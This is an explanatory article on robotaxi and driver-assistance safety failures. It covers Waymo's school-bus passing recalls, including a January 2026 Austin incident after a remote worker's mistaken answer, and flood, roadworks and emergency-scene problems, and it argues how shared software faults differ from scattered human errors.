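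Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all the crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired the system. The agency also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some of the questions.

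### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and stay stopped. On an undivided road in Texas, this applies to traffic in both directions. Waymo's cars often broke this rule after they had stopped or begun to stop for a bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they would set off again before the bus's signals had ended.

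NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a report of a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then sent the agency a list of 19 incidents. In one, the car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

The timing points to a software fault rather than a habit learned gradually from human drivers. The recall covers versions from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo's recall report also mentions features meant to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles. If those features treated a bus with flashing lights as a priority vehicle, they could have caused the car to move off. This is only an inference from the report, and the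 August release may have included retrained networks as well as new rules.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district recorded another violation on 1 December and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) quotes a district spokesperson as saying that Waymo refused.

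The best-documented incident came after the update. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an automated vehicle passed the bus while students were boarding.

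1. An empty Waymo heading east became the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

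Six vehicles, five of them driven by humans, passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt. Passing was evidently common that morning, although the account doesn't include the number of drivers who stopped. The Waymo stopped before anyone else and set off only after it received the wrong answer, so a copied habit doesn't explain its behaviour. The immediate cause was a human error in Waymo's operations. The design also contributed, because one mistaken reply was enough to send the car past a bus with its signals on.

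This incident doesn't show that remote staff caused the others. Waymo attributed the earlier ones to software in its recall, and the NTSB was still investigating the whole series in March. The district had documented 23 incidents by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

The November update did not solve the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin district placed five of its first 19 incidents after 5 November. If NHTSA counted all 14 earlier incidents, it must have identified at least 15 after the update. Austin had recorded at most nine post-update incidents by late January, so the rest would have happened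 elsewhere or later.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because citations depend on cameras and police, and schools close for the summer.

A fix for an occasional fault needs a lot of testing. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 200. If an update doesn't fix the fault, the fleet will still get through its next 100 buses without a violation about 61% of the time. Engineers would need to see about 600 encounters in a row without a violation, a run the unfixed cars would manage only 5% of the time. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could be true despite the violations, but nobody can check it without knowing how often its cars meet stopped buses and how often human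 drivers wrongly pass them.

A related fault has appeared with police officers. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo issued two recalls on 30 November 2026 covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. In both cases the car stopped and then moved too early, but the public evidence doesn't establish a shared cause.

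### Floods, roadworks and emergency scenes

Some of Waymo's other recalls involve scenes that are rare in ordinary driving. In one, cars could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. NHTSA says 3,791 systems were affected. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. These steps keep cars away from floods but do not improve their ability to recognise one.

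*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo issued the recall in June after several robotaxis had driven past closed ramps into roadworks. NHTSA describes the risk as entering a closed motorway construction zone and continuing at speed. Waymo planned an update to detect and avoid such zones, and restricted motorway driving in the meantime. A recall on 30 November also concerned closed motorway lanes. Companies sometimes file recalls for faults they have already fixed, so the November recall doesn't prove that the earlier measures failed.

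A lack of training examples is a fairly good explanation for these cases, because recordings contain few floods and people almost never drive into closed lanes. But a car must recognise a flood before it can respond to one, so poor perception may be just as important, and the remedies are consistent with either explanation.

Emergency scenes combine rare sights with unusual rules. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against those that did not address the problem. It gave no total for incidents or injuries.

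The letter rejects the idea that emergencies are "edge cases". A fleet can encounter them routinely even if a single human driver rarely does. Suppose a car meets an emergency scene once every 50,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year meets one about every four years, but a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week meets 80 a week. A human driver can also use knowledge from outside driving to work out what a firefighter's unfamiliar gesture means.

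In Austin, a Waymo held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got in and moved the car. Yarin and Anand (2026), who used to work on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, cite this in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* as an example of harm that crash statistics miss. They argue that robotaxis respond to almost any difficulty by stopping and contacting support. This is often sensible on a quiet street, but a stopped car can block a junction or an ambulance's path.

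Waymo's cars showed the same weakness on a larger scale during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when a number of them stalled. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. By this account, which comes only from Waymo, the cars had the right traffic rule but failed because of how they depended on remote staff. Waymo then updated the fleet to handle power cuts better.

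A backlog can form when many cars request help at once. If ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, and 300 cars send one at the same moment, the last car waits 15 minutes for its answer. If the same 300 requests were spread over a day, hardly any car would have to wait for a free worker.

### How these failures compare with human ones

People crash largely because of lapses. Distraction played a part in about two-thirds of the crashes in the naturalistic driving study by Dingus, Guo and colleagues. Driverless cars seem to avoid many such crashes, since Waymo's have far fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers and rarely run into the vehicle ahead.

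Percentages calculated from the documented failures wouldn't be comparable to the human figures, because regulators choose cases that look like defects, while the human figures come from a sample of all crashes. Investigators are also more likely to open a case on a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance than on one that scrapes a parked car.

Still, some of these errors would be strange in a sober person. Few people stop at a red light and then drive straight through it, or block an ambulance until a police officer moves the car. Human drivers make others too. Five people passed the same school bus as the Waymo, and people also drive into floodwater.

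Lapses also persist in cars with a human supervisor, who can be tired or distracted or can cause a crash directly. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla left the road at high speed in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police he had been using driver assistance, while a Tesla executive said the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the impact. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed either account. If Tesla is right, ordinary human error caused the crash, even though the car was equipped to drive itself.

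With driverless cars, some human mistakes happen outside the car instead of behind the wheel. The worker whose mistaken "No" sent a car past a school bus was not in the car. Passengers can also need help that a human driver would have given. Yarin and Anand report that Waymo called the emergency services nearly 99 times in its first nine months in Austin for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out. An unconscious passenger is far less dangerous than an unconscious driver, but still takes up an ambulance crew's time.

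Waymo's lower crash rates already include any crashes caused by new kinds of error, so its cars have prevented many more crashes than these errors have added. The rates don't include delayed ambulances or near misses with students. Calculating the overall effect on safety would require measuring those separately.

### One fault in thousands of cars

If 1,000 drivers each face a situation that a person gets wrong once in 1,000 times, one driver gets it wrong on average. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that more than four do is about 1 in 270. If 1,000 cars instead run the same software, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a fault that makes every car fail, the average is still one error, but either all the cars fail or none do.

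An average crash rate treats the two groups as equal, although their effects can be very different. A city can cope with 1,000 blocked lanes spread over a year much more easily than 1,000 in one evening. The San Francisco power cut caused a mild version of this problem by putting many cars in the same difficulty at once.

A shared fault can also keep harming the same people. If the fault occurs only at one junction, as may have happened in Joppa, the people who use that junction bear the risk, however safe the fleet is on average. Children at a school-bus stop are in a similar position.

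Repetition makes a fault easier to find and repair. NHTSA learned more from several incidents at one junction than it would have from the same number scattered across Maryland. Waymo could then change the software in more than 3,000 cars within weeks, whereas no police force could correct 3,000 drivers' habits that quickly. But an inadequate repair also reaches every car, as the November 2025 update did.

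The harm done before a repair depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault affects each car once every 2,000 days and takes 90 days to fix. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have

$$\frac{3{,}000}{2{,}000}\times 90=135$$

incidents in that time. With 20,000 cars, the size Waymo reportedly plans to reach, there would be 900. A company can limit the damage by releasing new software to a few cars first. In a trial with 100 cars, the same fault would cause only four or five incidents in 90 days, which might be too few for engineers to recognise a pattern.
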